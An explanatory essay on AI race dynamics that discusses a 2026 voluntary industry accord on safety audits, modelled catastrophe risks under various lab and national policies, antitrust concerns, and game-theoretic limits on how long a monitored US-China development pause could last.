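In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI. Evaluators who work alongside engineers can run some checks earlier, which shortens the delay at the end. But only the other two steps would make rivals wait too, and no company can take those alone.

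On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it, each company agrees to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
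- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties for breaking it and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. It could lead the signers to spend similar amounts of time and money on audits. It does less about performance penalties, because a company with lighter safeguards can keep its faster product unless the signers agree on standards that rule this out. The signers plan to meet regularly to set such standards.

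The three-lab scenario gives a rough idea of what audits could achieve without a speed limit. If audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research would lower it to 4%. The difference is large partly because, without the limit, the labs respond to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers. Real companies need customers' money, so they would probably speed up less.

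If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old pace, but they would speed up and the risk would end at 66%. Risk compensation cancels about a quarter of the reduction here, but all of it in the two-firm example.

The accord's text suggests that governments may later turn its steps into law. A law could bind companies that refuse to sign and stop signers from dropping out when competition intensifies. Its effect on a race would depend on when the audit takes place. If every developer has to pass one before release, none can gain time by skipping it. If developers can release first and publish the audit later, the careful ones still lose time.

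| Measure | Cost it evens out | Who has to comply | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Some of the time spent on testing | Companies that volunteer | All others |
| White House accord | Some spending on controls and audits | Nobody, but six companies have promised to | All other developers, such as Z.ai |
| Law requiring audits before release | Delay from the audit | Developers the law covers | Developers beyond its reach |
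| Common limit on capability research | Delay from slower development | Every lab under the limit | Foreign labs, if the limit is national |

### Do such rules protect the leaders?

Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. A $20 million audit would take 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget, but 10% of a $200 million one. A joint pause also preserves the current ranking, which suits whoever is ahead.

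Lawmakers could reduce the first problem by exempting developers that are far from the frontier. They would have to keep the exempt group small, because a developer that trails the leader by less time than an audit takes could use its exemption to take the lead.

An agreement among competitors to slow down can also look like a cartel. Customers would get more of the current models' computing power but wait longer for better models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that even the agreement's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. US Justice Department guidance allows weighing the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting. The paper argues for treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A limit set by a public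 authority would give companies less opportunity to write the rules in their own favour.

### When the rival is another country

A national rule can even out costs among a country's developers, but it leaves them exposed to competition from foreign ones. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and keeps racing whatever the leader does. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends once one country finishes developing its AI, for instance because that country can then protect everyone from the other country's AI.

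| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends with the first success | If the follower's AI remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Caps the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

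The last two rules reduce the danger from the leader's own AI when it has no rival, but in the left-hand column they are worse than racing. Both slow development the most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up and two very capable and risky programmes run side by side.

The fear of losing to a rival country is therefore a good argument against some rules, but not against all restraint. In this example, a 12-month pause at the start does far better than racing and uses up the lead without letting the follower overtake. However, Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally useful early or late. If researchers learn much more from a finished system, as Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a late pause would look better than it does here.

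In the right-hand column, however, where the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader has finished, no rule brings the risk below 86%, so the leader needs the follower to become safer too.

### How long could a joint pause last?

Two countries that pause together can both do late safety work without losing ground to each other. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. The pause would not cover other countries unless they joined. Each side would also need enough time to respond if the other cheated.

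A lead provides that time at first, but Gan points out that it provides less time as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. In the example, a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs less than six, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

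To see when an agreement breaks down, say that keeping it is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. A cheat that is caught in time ends up in the open race. If the chance of catching it is *q*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

2.5 ≥ *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2,

which means that *q* has to be at least 32%. Inspectors have less time to reach that 32% as the pause goes on, so monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race.

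| Length of the pause so far | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 months | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

With these numbers, the agreement can last almost 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement can't begin. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after catching a cheat, the limit falls to 11 months. The limit rises to 25.5 months if the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, because keeping the agreement is then worth more to both sides.

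Gan chose the values and the price of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three.

The threat to restart must also be believable. If an open race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting, and the rival would know it. The agreement then works only from about month 6, when safety research has made racing less dangerous, until month 10.

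Closely matched countries are even less able to bear these costs. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. The two could never start an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost.

The time to respond shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. They could prevent this by freezing their stock of chips as well as their research, and inspectors already counting chips could verify the freeze. But freezing the stock of chips would also limit how many customers each country's existing AI could serve, which would make the pause more expensive.
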